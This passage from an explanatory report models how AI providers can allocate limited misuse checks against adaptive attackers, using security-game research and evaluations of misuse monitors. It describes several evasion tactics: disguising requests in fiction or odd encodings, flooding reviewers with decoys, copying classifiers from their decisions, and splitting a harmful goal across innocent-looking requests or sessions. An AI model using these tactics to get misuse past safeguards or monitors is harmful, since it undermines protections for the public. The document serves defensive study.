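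The method of Shah and colleagues chooses checks for each passenger on arrival, given the current queues. It sets a hard limit on risk and minimises delay within that limit. It can do this because different combinations of checks can give the same protection. With the invented detection rates used earlier for H, sending every request through the probe and the large classifier limits the attacker to an expected payoff of 7.00. The provider can achieve the same limit by sending every request through the probe and a random two in seven to a reviewer as well. It can use the first option when reviewers have a backlog and the second when the classifier does.

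A neural network learns when to switch. If it outputs a mixture of checks that breaks the risk limit, the method blends in just enough of a safe mixture to satisfy the limit. The limit therefore holds for every passenger, even during training. In simulations with real departure times, passengers waited about 25% less on average than under a fixed hourly policy with the same risk. The advantage shrank when arrivals were spread more evenly, because there were fewer bursts to adapt to.

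### Ranking alerts

Company security teams face a similar overload of alerts from their intrusion-detection software. Schlenker (2018), in *Game-Theoretic Threat Screening and Deceptive Techniques for Cyber Defense*, describes the 2013 attack on the retailer Target, in which the software raised alarms that staff missed among all the others. Teams often rank alerts by severity and work down the list, but an attacker who knows this prefers methods that trigger low-severity alerts.

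Schlenker's cyber-alert allocation games extend the threat screening game: alerts take different amounts of time to review, and one attack method can trigger different types of alert, each with some probability.

Suppose 100 high-severity and 100 medium-severity alerts arrive each day and analysts can review 100. Method A produces a high alert 80% of the time and a medium one otherwise, and method B does the reverse. If the analysts review all the high alerts, they catch A 80% of the time but B only 20%, so an attacker who would do equal damage with either method uses B. If they review a random half of all alerts, they catch each method half the time.

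Review times change the budget but leave the equalising rule as it was. Suppose reviews take six minutes in H and two in M, and the reviewers have 60,000 minutes a day. Setting

$$20{,}000 \times 6\left(1 - \frac{z}{10}\right) + 80{,}000 \times 2\left(1 - \frac{z}{6}\right) = 60{,}000$$

gives $z = 5.69$, with coverage of 43.1% in H and 5.2% in M. Starting with the most severe class would use all the time on half of H and leave a worst-case harm of 6.00 in M.

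This is still a simple calculation with a single pool of reviewers, but finding the best allocation becomes NP-hard when review time depends on both the analyst and the type of alert. Schlenker also lists assumptions that would not hold for a real security team, namely that the number of alerts and the review times are known and that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the defender's strategy.

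### Flooding the reviewers

The assumed number of alerts is especially unreliable because an attacker can increase it. If someone sends 20,000 harmless decoys into H, doubling its traffic to 40,000 requests a day, the effect depends on how the provider has written its policy.

| Policy | Coverage of H | Coverage of M | Deep checks needed | Worst-case harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 47.8% | 13.0% | 20,000 | 5.22 |
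| Same number of checks in each class | 23.9% | 13.0% | 20,000 | 7.61 |
| Recomputed coverage | 42.3% | 3.8% | 20,000 | 5.77 |
| Same coverage as before | 47.8% | 13.0% | 29,565 | 5.22 |

With a fixed number of checks per class, the decoys use up half the checks in H, and an attacker who hides a real request among them has an expected payoff 46% higher than before. A provider that recomputes its coverage moves about 7,400 checks from M to H and limits the increase to 11%. Keeping the old coverage preserves the protection only if the provider can run 9,565 more checks a day. If a fixed number of reviewers do the checks, the backlog grows by 9,565 checks a day instead.

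Recomputing helps less against larger floods. With 30,000 decoys, all the checks go to H and worst-case harm reaches 6.00. With 80,000, it reaches 8.00. Decoys in M do less damage, since 20,000 of them raise worst-case harm only to 5.36, so a provider should watch most closely for sudden growth in its most harmful classes. To maintain its coverage, the provider needs about half a deep check more for each decoy in H. The outcome therefore depends on whether a request costs the attacker more than half a deep check costs the provider, and on how cheaply the provider can recognise and discard decoys.

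A flood can also be an attack in itself. Bhattacharya, Bopardikar and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber Threat Screening Using a Queuing-Based Game-Theoretic Approach*, study an attacker who wants legitimate requests to drop out of a system, while the defender chooses how many inspection nodes to run. They combine a Stackelberg game with the Erlang-B formula, which engineers use to calculate how many telephone calls fail because all the lines are busy. With $n$ inspection nodes and a load of $a$ (the number of requests that would be under inspection on average if none dropped out), the share of requests lost is

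$$\frac{a^n/n!}{\sum_{k=0}^{n} a^k/k!}.$$

Ten nodes with a load of 7 lose about 8% of requests. If an attacker doubles the load to 14, the nodes lose about 38%, and legitimate requests are lost at the same rate as the attacker's.

### The cost to harmless users

Even without an attack, every check delays some harmless users and blocks others. Anthropic accepted many such disruptions when it launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse in that field could be catastrophic and that a precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer. Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, answered the blocked queries instead. In August 2026, a retrained classifier reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's tests, but questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design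 still went to the weaker model.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests. Under what it calls a safety margin, a request must look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In the system card for Fable 5.1, it reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch but more triggers than Opus 5, again because of a wider margin. OpenAI's safeguards show the same trade-off. In tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 1% to 4.7%.

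The basic model can include the harm from wrongful blocks. Suppose deep checks wrongly block 1% of the harmless requests they examine, 20 adaptive attackers arrive each day, and a wrongful block does harm $k$, measured in the same units as the harm values. In the running example, each of the first 8,000 checks lowers the harm from the 20 attackers by 0.01 in total and causes 0.01 wrongful blocks, so it is worthwhile if $k$ is below 1. After that, the checks have to cover M as well, and each prevents only 0.0013 of harm, so $k$ has to be below 0.13. A provider that put $k$ at 0.5 should stop at 8,000 checks, even if the other 12,000 were free.

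A blocked homework question is surely far less than a twentieth as bad as a successful request about a dangerous pathogen, which would be a reason to use every check. But serious attackers may be far rarer than 20 a day. If there is one every thousand days, even the first checks in H are worthwhile only if a wrongful block is less than 1/200,000 as bad as a successful pathogen request. The case for broad blocking therefore depends on the size of the worst harm and the number of people trying to cause it, and nobody knows either number well.

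Providers can verify users, which takes many harmless experts out of the heavily blocked classes. OpenAI gives vetted security researchers and life-science organisations some assistance that it blocks for everyone else, and Anthropic has a similar programme for life scientists. Verification also gives attackers a reason to acquire a verified account, so OpenAI includes compromised trusted accounts in its threat model.

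## Wrong risk estimates and disguised requests

The allocations so far have relied on the provider knowing how much harm an attempt in each class would do, and on every request being in the class where it belongs. A real provider will get some of this wrong. It may misjudge the harm value of a class, or its classifier may accidentally put harmless or harmful requests in the wrong class. An attacker may also cause a misclassification by disguising his request. In the running example, these errors do very different amounts of damage, and some accidental errors do none.

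### Wrong harm values

Suppose the provider estimates that a successful attempt in M, the questions about breaking into networks, does harm of 6, but it really does 9. The old allocation covers 13.0% of M, so the expected harm from an attacker who chooses M is 7.83. With the correct value, the provider would have moved about 4,260 checks from H to M, and worst-case harm would have been 7.35. The misallocation therefore adds only 0.48 to the harm, and the rest of the increase from the 5.22 the provider expected comes from M being more dangerous than it thought.

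Overvaluing M does more harm than undervaluing it. If the provider values M at 9 when the true value is 6, it covers only 26.5% of H, and an attacker who asks about pathogens has an expected payoff of 7.35 instead of 5.22. Each check matters more in H because the class is small.

Suppose the provider knows only that the value of M is between 6 and 9. It could plan for the worst case by assuming M is 9. It could also minimise the largest regret, as Manski's planner did with search rates. Regret is the extra harm from a plan compared with the best plan in hindsight.

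| Plan | Coverage of H | Coverage of M | Worst-case harm if M is worth 6 | Worst-case harm if M is worth 9 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume 6 | 47.8% | 13.0% | 5.22 | 7.83 | 0.48 |
| Assume 9 (worst case) | 26.5% | 18.4% | 7.35 | 7.35 | 2.13 |
| Minimax regret | 43.9% | 14.0% | 5.61 | 7.74 | 0.39 |

If the original estimate of 6 was right, the worst-case plan allows 41% more harm than necessary and the minimax-regret plan allows 7.5% more. Planning for the midpoint, 7.5, is not a good compromise either, since its largest regret is 1.10.

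Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014) introduced the regret criterion to security games in *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty*, and they show how wasteful worst-case planning can be. In their example, a defender with one guard and three targets knows its own payoffs but has only wide ranges for the attacker's. If the attacker strikes target 1, the defender gets −7 without a guard and −6 with one. At target 2 it gets −6 or 5, and at target 3 it gets −5 or 3. The worst-case plan always guards target 1 because it has the lowest payoff, although guarding it gains only 1. If the attacker turns out to prefer target 2, the defender gets −6 when it could have had 5, a regret of 11. The minimax-regret plan covers the three targets 34%, 44% and 22% of the time, and its largest regret is 6.2.

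The criterion is harder to compute than the ordinary equilibrium. With 50 targets, the algorithm took about ten minutes on the hardware of the time. De Nittis and Trovò describe a version that finds the exact plan in polynomial time when one side's gain is the other's loss and the attacker chooses perfectly. The running example meets both conditions.

Regret also helps a provider decide which estimates to improve first. In the method Nguyen's group proposes, the defender asks an expert whether a payoff lies above the middle of its range, choosing each question by how much the answer should reduce the largest regret. In tests with 20 targets, regret fell faster with this method than with randomly chosen questions. In the running example, finding out whether M is worth more than 7.5 would cut the largest regret from 0.39 to below 0.20, whatever the answer. Finding out whether the ordinary requests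 in L are worth 0.5 or 4 would not help, since the class gets no checks in either case.

### Uncertainty about what attackers want

A provider may be fairly sure how much harm an attack would do but not know what attackers hope to gain. In the earlier example, success was worth 7 to the attacker in H and 8 in M. The coverage that was best for those values led to a much larger loss for the defender if the attacker valued H slightly more than the defender thought.

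*Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) replaces each of the attacker's payoffs with a range. For any coverage, the defender can calculate the least and the most that the attacker might expect from each target. The attacker can always get at least the largest of these minimums. A target whose maximum is lower than that can never be his best choice, so the defender can ignore it. The defender then chooses the coverage that gives it the best result at whichever remaining target is worst for it.

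Suppose the provider believes the attacker values success at 6 to 8 in H and 7 to 9 in M. Covering about 28.2% of H and 17.9% of M makes M more attractive than H even if success is worth 8 in H and only 7 in M.

| Plan | Loss if H is worth 7 and M is worth 8 | Largest loss within the ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Best coverage for 7 and 8 | 4.67 | 8.89 |
| Plan for the ranges | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Ignore the attacker's motives | 5.22 | 5.22 |

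Planning for the ranges instead of the point estimates loses 0.25 if the point estimates are right, but avoids a loss of nearly 0.5 if they are slightly wrong. It stops doing better than ignoring the attacker's motives once the ranges allow H to be worth more than about 1.67 times as much to him as M.

Kiekintveld and colleagues tested the method on 200 random games. Against an attacker whose payoffs matched the defender's original estimates, the robust plans did slightly worse than the standard ones, a loss they call the price of robustness. In other tests, they drew the attacker's payoffs from known probability distributions. Treating the average payoff as certain performed poorly in every setting, while the interval method matched or came close to the best specialised algorithms and ran much faster. All the games were artificial, so the tests show how the plans perform under errors of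 an assumed size, but not how large real experts' errors are.

### Requests in the wrong class by accident

Suppose the classifier that sorts requests mistakes 20% of the requests that belong in H and M for ordinary ones and puts them in L, which gets no checks. It makes this error equally often on harmless and harmful requests, and an attacker cannot tell in advance whether it will misclassify his.

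If the provider keeps its old coverage, an attempt in H has only an 80% chance of facing the 47.8% check rate, and worst-case harm rises to 6.17. But harmless requests are missing from H and M too, so H and M contain a fifth fewer requests and the old coverage uses only 16,000 checks. The provider can use the other 4,000 to raise coverage to 59.8% in H and 16.3% in M. An attempt in H then faces a check with probability 0.8 × 59.8%, or 47.8%, and worst-case harm returns to 5.22.

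Errors in the other direction increase harm because ordinary traffic is so large. If the classifier puts 1% of L into H by mistake, H grows by 9,000 harmless requests, and worst-case harm rises to 5.48 even after the provider recomputes its coverage. Reducing false alarms on everyday questions can therefore protect against pathogen misuse even if the classifier flags no additional attempts.

Accidental errors do little harm only as long as attackers can't exploit them. If a classifier misclassifies questions in a particular dialect or format, an attacker who notices the pattern can start writing that way.

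### The cost of disguise

When attackers cause the errors, their requests leave H and M but the harmless traffic stays. Suppose an attacker who disguises a question from H or M gets it into L 20% of the time, and otherwise it lands in its proper class. An attempt in class $i$ then does expected harm of

$$v_i\,(1 - 0.8\,c_i).$$

Checks that reach every request but catch only 80% of misuse give the same expression, so a 20% disguise rate costs exactly as much as a fall in sensitivity from 100% to 80%. More generally, if disguise works with probability $d$ and both H and M receive checks, the lowest achievable worst-case harm is

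$$z = \frac{N_H + N_M - (1-d)B}{N_H/v_H + N_M/v_M}.$$

The disguise rate only scales down the budget $B$, so a 20% rate hurts the provider as much as losing 4,000 of its 20,000 checks.

| Disguise succeeds | Worst-case harm, old allocation | Worst-case harm, recomputed | Recomputed coverage of H | Recomputed coverage of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.22 | 5.22 | 47.8% | 13.0% |
| 20% of the time | 6.17 | 5.48 | 56.5% | 10.9% |
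| 40% | 7.13 | 5.74 | 71.0% | 7.2% |
| 60% | 8.09 | 6.00 | 100% | 0% |
| 80% | 9.04 | 8.00 | 100% | 0% |

The provider can offset much of the effect of disguise by moving checks from M to H, until it checks all of H. Beyond a rate of 60%, worst-case harm rises by 1 for every increase of ten percentage points, and the only good remedy left is to improve the sorting classifier. Rates in the middle of the table are realistic, since Google DeepMind's probe missed 42% of rewritten attack prompts.

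Disguising a question can also make the answer less useful. Someone who wraps a question about a virus in a children's story may get a children's story back. Suppose a disguised question gets past the sorting 20% of the time, but any answer to it is less useful, and so less harmful, than the answer to a plain one. Under the original allocation, a plain question in H brings 5.22, and a disguised one brings 6.17 multiplied by the share of usefulness that survives. Disguise therefore stops helping the attacker once it destroys more than about 15% of the answer's value, and the original allocation is optimal again. If it destroys 10%, recomputed coverage gives a worst-case harm of 5.28. A provider can measure this loss by grading the answers that disguised questions receive, as Anthropic did in its red-teaming.

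The provider can also deter disguise by always running a deep check on any request in H or M that shows signs of it, such as an odd encoding or a fictional frame around a technical question. An attacker who disguises a pathogen question then succeeds only if it reaches L, for an expected payoff of 2.0, and does better to ask plainly.

But harmless people also write fiction and paste in oddly encoded text. If 5% of the harmless requests in H and M look like disguises, the rule uses 5,000 checks on them, and worst-case harm is 5.49, no better than the 5.48 the provider could get by tolerating disguise and recomputing its coverage. At a 20% disguise rate, the rule helps only if fewer than about 4.8% of harmless requests look like disguises, and at a 40% rate, the limit is about 9%.

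### Randomising around a threshold

Requests are easiest to disguise when the provider checks every request above a fixed risk score and none below it. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* describes this weakness in spam filters and intrusion detectors.

The equalising rule works for risk scores as well as classes. Suppose class H has 20,000 harmless requests, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the provider has 4,000 checks for the class. An attacker can rewrite his question to get any score, but lowering the score makes the answer proportionally less useful, so a question that scores 0.5 can do harm of 5 instead of 10.

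With a fixed threshold, the provider checks every request that scores above 0.8. The attacker rewrites his question to score just under 0.8 and gets 8. If the provider instead checks a request with score $s$ with probability $1 - 0.44/s$, and checks none that score below 0.44, the attacker expects about 4.4 at every score from 0.44 upwards. This policy checks 56% of requests with a score of 1, 45% at 0.8 and 12% at 0.5. It uses 4,000 checks, as the threshold does, and nearly halves the harm.

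The size of the gain depends on the assumption that a lower score means a less useful answer. If attackers can lower the score without making the answer less useful, they will lower it as far as they can, and no pattern of checks based on the score will stop them.

### Profiles that attackers can game

An AI provider's closest equivalent to an airport's passenger profiles is a risk rating for accounts. *An Analysis of the Impact of Passenger Profiling for Transportation Security* (Cavusoglu, Koh and Raghunathan, 2010) compares three ways to organise passenger screening.

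- Without profiling, every passenger goes through a screening device.
- Under the arrangement that the Transportation Security Administration used with CAPPS, staff inspect by hand everyone whom the profile classifies as a likely attacker, and everyone else goes through the device.
- In a two-device arrangement, both groups go through devices, but the agency tunes one device for likely attackers and the other for likely normal passengers.

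The comparison uses four measures: cost, the number of attackers detected, the reliability of the device's alarms and the inconvenience to normal passengers. The CAPPS arrangement beats no profiling on all four if and only if the profile is good enough relative to the device. If the device is good enough, profiling can be worse on all four. With two tuned devices, profiling makes alarms more reliable, inconveniences fewer normal passengers and raises overall welfare, even when the device is very good.

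An invented example shows why the relative quality matters. A device screens 100,000 passengers, catches 90% of attackers and raises false alarms on 2% of harmless passengers. A poor profile flags 40% of attackers and 5% of harmless passengers, and a good one flags 60% and 1%. Staff inspect everyone the profile or the device flags. The last column shows what the device alone would catch if the agency lowered its alarm threshold until staff did as many inspections as with the profile. This comparison assumes that the device's scores for attackers and harmless passengers form bell curves of equal width.

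| Arrangement | Harmless passengers inspected | Attackers caught | Caught by the device alone with as many inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device alone | 2,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Poor profile, then device | 6,900 | 94% | 97% |
| Good profile, then device | 2,980 | 96% | 93% |

Using the poor profile raises the share of attackers caught from 90% to 94%, but staff would have caught more by spending the same effort on additional alarms from the device. A provider that sends every request from a suspicious account straight to a human reviewer may waste effort in the same way. Lowering the classifier's threshold for those accounts, as in the two-device arrangement, uses both the suspicion about the account and the classifier's score.

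None of this allows for attackers who change their attributes to fool the profile, but a later model, *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security*, does. It compares no profiling with two arrangements, CAPPS and one in which everyone goes through a device whose settings depend on the profile. If the agency sets up profiling optimally, both arrangements do at least as well as no profiling on total cost, the share of normal passengers inspected and the share of attackers detected. The benefit grows as the profile becomes harder to fool. Neither arrangement is better than the other on every measure.

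This result is more favourable to profiling than the 2010 one, probably because an agency that can choose how to use the profile can rely on it very little. The finding supports giving some weight to a signal that attackers can manipulate, but it doesn't justify a provider's assuming that its account ratings are as accurate as they were before attackers learned to fake them.

### Classifiers that anticipate the attacker

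So far the provider has only decided where to check, using a fixed classifier to sort requests. It can also train the classifier with the attacker's reaction in mind. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) applies this approach to spam. An email service leads by committing to a filter. The senders, modeled as a single player, see the filter and alter their future messages, with a penalty that grows with the square of the change.

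An earlier approach had the email service and the senders move at the same time. Its equilibrium protects the service only if the senders know nothing about the filter before they write, but they can learn about it by sending test messages. Brückner and Scheffer also do not assume that the senders want to do as much damage as possible. A fraudster wants money from stolen account details, which is not the exact opposite of what the service wants, so a filter built against senders who only want to do damage may be too pessimistic.

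Their filter gives each message a score that is a weighted sum of its features. If $x$ lists the features of a message and $w$ the weights, the sender's best altered message is

$$\dot{x} = x + \tau w.$$

The sender changes each feature in proportion to the filter's weight on it. The factor $\tau$, which is negative for a spammer who wants a low score, depends on how much he gains from a lower score and how much he loses by making the changes. The service can substitute this reaction into its training problem and choose the weights that work best on the altered messages.

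In Brückner and Scheffer's model, the sender faces the same penalty rate for changing any feature. An invented extension with different rates shows which features a provider should trust. Suppose a misuse attempt has a value of 1 on two features, suspicious wording and suspicious account history, and a harmless request has 0 on both. The provider's two weights add up to 1, so an unaltered attempt scores 1. The penalty rate is 1 for wording and 10 for history, and the attacker minimizes his score plus, for each feature, half the rate times the square of the change. He then lowers the score by the square of the weight on wording plus a tenth of the square of the weight on history.

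| Weight on wording | Weight on history | Score after the attacker's changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A filter that uses only wording cannot tell a reworded misuse attempt from a harmless request. The best weights are proportional to how hard each feature is to alter, so wording, which is easy to alter, still gets a little weight. In practice, the provider would also have to consider how well each feature separates misuse from ordinary use before anyone alters it. For example, a student with a new account has no account history, so the provider could not use it to recognize them as an ordinary user.

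*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the model requires the defender to know the attacker's costs and every action available to him. These are as hard to estimate as the payoffs in a security game. The training problem is also hard to solve, and Brückner and Scheffer's method guarantees only a locally optimal filter. For linear predictors with squared errors, *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) offers a fast method that finds a globally optimal one.

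Keeping the classifier secret is not a reliable alternative. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, prove that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from examples, an attacker can efficiently learn a near-perfect copy from its decisions. The attacker can then predict which wordings will pass. Choosing at random between two classifiers for each request limits the copy's accuracy. If the two disagree on 10% of requests and are equally likely to be chosen, the attacker's best copy gets about 5% of decisions wrong.

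In the variants they study, the defender should usually either choose between the two classifiers with a fair coin, which is best against highly targeted attacks, or always use the more accurate one, which tends to be best against indiscriminate attacks. In their tests on Enron emails, randomising made copying harder when the classifiers had few training examples. The advantage faded with many examples, probably because both classifiers came to make nearly the same decisions. A provider that trains two large classifiers on the same data should therefore not expect much protection from randomising between them.

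*Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) connects this line of research to the allocation of limited checks. Its method first estimates from past data what attackers would prefer to send, then chooses the probability of inspecting each kind of input, given the inspection budget and the ways attackers could evade. The second step is a linear program like the one for request classes, but with a probability for every combination of features. Fifty yes-or-no features have about 10¹⁵ combinations, which is far too many, so the method represents the inspection policy with a small set of simple functions. It also starts with only a few of the attacker's possible evasions and repeatedly adds the attacker's best response to the current policy. If a provider used this method, a request's chance of a deep check would depend on all its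 features together and would take into account the innocent-looking variants an attacker might switch to.

### Wording, account history and verified identity

Wording is the easiest thing to fake, since an attacker can have another model rewrite his question in seconds. An old account with a harmless record takes months to build, although he may be able to buy one. A verified identity or membership of a research institution is even harder to obtain, but access programmes like those of OpenAI and Anthropic also make faking one more rewarding.

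An unverified claim in a prompt, such as "I am a virologist", should not count at all. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, by Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, studies agencies that score people using both facts the agencies already know and facts people report about themselves. It proves that without audits, a scoring rule must ignore the self-reported facts completely to leave nobody with a reason to lie.

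With a limited number of audits and a fixed score threshold, the best policy is to audit at random, with equal probability, everyone who might have gained by lying. The agency should not spend audits on people whose claims must be true given what it already knows. If being approved is worth 1 to an applicant, and a liar whom the agency catches loses the approval and pays a further penalty $c$, lying doesn't pay once the audit probability reaches

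$$\frac{1}{1+c}.$$

For example, a provider that receives 500 doubtful applications and can investigate 100 of them needs a penalty four times as large as the benefit of approval. If a liar loses only the approval, $c$ is zero and the provider has to investigate all 500.

The vetting can also fail. Airports face this problem with PreCheck, the TSA's lighter screening programme described earlier. Song and Zhuang (2018) account for both strategic applicants and screening errors in *Modeling Precheck Parallel Screening Process in the Face of Strategic Applicants*.

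The running example shows how accurate the vetting has to be. Suppose 15,000 of the 20,000 daily requests in H come from vetted researchers, and the provider stops checking them. It then has 20,000 checks for the other 5,000 requests in H and for M, which lowers the harm from an attacker with an ordinary account from 5.22 to 4.70. But because applying for vetting is free, every attacker applies, and those the provider rejects go back to ordinary accounts.

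| Attackers wrongly approved | Expected harm per attacker |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.70 |
| 5% | 4.96 |
| 9.8% | 5.22 |
| 20% | 5.76 |

An approved attacker does the full harm of 10. The exemption therefore reduces harm only if vetting stops more than about nine in ten of the attackers who apply. If it stops fewer, the provider should check vetted accounts as often as the others. In this model, no check rate in between is better than both.

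The calculation leaves out the main benefit of exemptions, which goes to harmless users. Under the original allocation, about 7,200 of the vetted researchers' requests would face a deep check every day, each with a chance of delay or a wrongful block. The calculation also leaves out some of the danger, because one approved attacker can spread a project over many requests. Exemptions did far better in the case where new and established accounts belonged to separate groups of attackers, because no attacker there could apply for one.

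## One harmful goal spread over many requests or accounts

The basic game treats one request as one attack. But a person may spread a harmful project over many questions, each of which a harmless person could ask. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than how to build a bomb. A deep check of any one of these questions would probably have cleared it.

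### The chance that every part gets through

Suppose an attacker splits his goal into $n$ parts and needs an answer to each. The provider deep-checks a part with probability $c$, and a check recognises the part as misuse with probability $d$. If one recognised part ends the attempt, the attacker succeeds with probability

$$(1 - cd)^n.$$

If the defender checks 2% of requests and a check recognises a part of a split request 10% of the time, all five parts of a request pass 99% of the time. A plain request passes 98% of the time at that coverage, even if a check always recognises it, so splitting gains the attacker almost nothing. Splitting matters more where coverage is high. In the running example, the defender checks 47.8% of requests in H, the pathogen questions, and a plain question there has an expected harm of 5.22. The table shows the expected harm if the attacker splits the question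 and all the parts stay in H.

| Recognition of each part | Five parts | Twenty parts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.83 | 3.75 |
| 25% | 5.29 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 2.55 | 0.04 |

Each part gives the screener another chance to catch the attacker, so splitting helps him only if the parts look much less suspicious than the whole. With five parts, splitting helps only if a check would recognise each part less than about 26% of the time. At low coverage, the limit for $n$ parts is roughly $1/n$, or 20% for five parts and 5% for twenty.

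The formula treats the checks as independent. If a classifier tends to recognise either all the parts of a project or none, the attacker is more likely to get every part through. For example, if the provider checks every request and recognises 10% of parts, all five parts of a project pass 59% of the time when the misses are independent, but 90% of the time when the classifier recognises all or none. The formula also assumes that the provider ends the attempt once it recognises a part. If the provider only refuses that one request, the attacker can try again.

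Splitting a harmful task can also worsen the result, because a later part may depend on an earlier answer. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models two harmful tasks in several forms. The attacker obtained at least half of what they needed in 18.7% of attempts with a single prompt and in 37.4% with separate sessions, which share no memory. Some failures came from missing context, and splitting made no meaningful difference for two of the models.

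The defender's larger problem is that innocent-looking parts may not stay in H. If all five look like everyday questions, they fall into L, which gets no checks under the equalising rule, and the attacker can expect the full 10. Moving the entire budget to L would cover only 2.2% of that class. If each check had a 10% chance of recognising a part as harmful, the expected harm would fall only to 9.89.

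### Accounts and conversations as the targets

If the five requests come from one account, the provider can check them together. Suppose such a check recognises the goal 80% of the time, because the requests make sense together. At 30% coverage, the attempt passes with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.8, or 76%.

The share of attempts that pass falls from 99% to 76% mostly because the provider reads more. Reading 30% of all records takes fifteen times as much work as reading 2% of all requests. With the original amount of reading, the provider could check 2% of the records, and 98.4% of attempts would pass. Pooling alone therefore raises the share of attempts caught from 1.0% to 1.6%. To catch many more without reading more, the provider has to choose which records to read, which is the original allocation problem with accounts in place of requests.

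Suppose the million daily requests in the running example come from 200,000 accounts that send five each. The provider sorts the accounts by the most harmful project that their pooled requests could serve. It puts 6,000 accounts in the pathogen class, 24,000 in the network class and 170,000 in the rest, with harm values of 10, 6 and 1 as before. Reading one record uses five deep checks, so the provider can read 4,000 records a day. With 80% recognition, the equalising rule becomes

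$$\frac{6{,}000}{0.8}\left(1 - \frac{z}{10}\right) + \frac{24{,}000}{0.8}\left(1 - \frac{z}{6}\right) = 4{,}000,$$

which gives $z = 5.83$, with coverage of 52.2% for pathogen accounts and 3.6% for network accounts.

For an unsplit question, this is slightly worse than the expected harm of 5.22 under checks on single requests. But the same limit applies when an attacker splits the question, as long as the provider classifies his account correctly. If the provider fails to detect 40% of split projects and leaves those accounts in the unchecked class, the harm he is expected to cause rises to 7.50.

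A conversation can be the target in the same way. It is the easier unit to start with because the provider already has the earlier messages when the model answers the next one. An attacker can get around this by opening a new conversation.

### Monitors that keep a record

Sorting 200,000 records a day calls for a monitor, an automated system that scans the traffic and flags what looks suspicious. Since 2025, several groups have tested monitors that keep information from earlier requests.

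Isak and Dressman compared three monitors, all running on the same model, on 336 scenarios. A monitor that checked each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks. One that selected the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions caught 72.0%. Their own system, Magnet, caught 75.0%. Magnet uses an expert-written list of the components that each kind of attack needs. After every session, a model marks the components that the assistant's answers supplied. The marks accumulate for each user, and Magnet flags a user who has collected enough of the components for any one attack.

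The gap between 72% and 75% is only about five attacks, but the two designs responded differently when the researchers flooded the history with copies of one session. By 25 copies, the 20-message monitor's sensitivity had fallen from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's stayed between 62% and 73% throughout. Copies add no new ticks to Magnet's list, and nothing can remove an old one. Magnet's weakness is that it cannot detect an attack that no expert has broken down into list items in advance.

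Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them together. They measured the result by AUC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 for the larger of their two models, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the smaller one, which they had trained on the attacks. Mixing many harmless prompts into a harmful user's history still raised the false positive rate of every classifier they considered.

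Giving a monitor the complete history doesn't ensure that it will detect a harmful goal spread over many sessions. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested a model that read every prompt in order and one that saw a single session at a time. Both lost about half their sensitivity on attacks that are invisible within any one session, even though the full history fit easily in the model's memory. A monitor limited to 50 selected items avoided a similar drop. The test used one family of models and two sets of 54 scenarios, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

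*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores, using attacks based on 24 reported cyber campaigns. A judge that saw one prompt at a time did little better than chance because the attacks were made of prompts chosen to pass it. Seven detectors that linked a user's sessions reached F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.96. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are real, and 1 is perfect. However, a language model wrote the harmless sessions, and the first batch was almost trivially easy to tell from the attacks. The researchers then matched the two sets more closely but left a full audit of the remaining differences to later work, so the detectors may partly be detecting differences in how the data was made.

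### When the flag comes

All of these tests measure whether a monitor flags an attack. A provider also needs the flag at a useful moment, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) measures this. The Oxford benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts in which an AI agent carries out a user's tasks with tools such as email and web search. In some, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In others, the harmful instruction arrives through a tool, such as an email the agent reads.

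The researchers compared 17 monitor configurations and allowed each to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. They marked a harm window in each harmful transcript. The window opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it takes the action that completes the goal. In one 72-message transcript, the window opens when the agent sets out to send a deceptive email and closes 43 messages later, when it mails out the stolen passwords. A monitor earns credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

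The table shows four of the monitors on split requests, all running on the same model.

| What the monitor rates | Attacks flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, read alone | 78% | 33% |
| The user's tasks together, with the whole conversation in view | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, with the whole conversation in view | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that a first step extracts | 93% | 50% |

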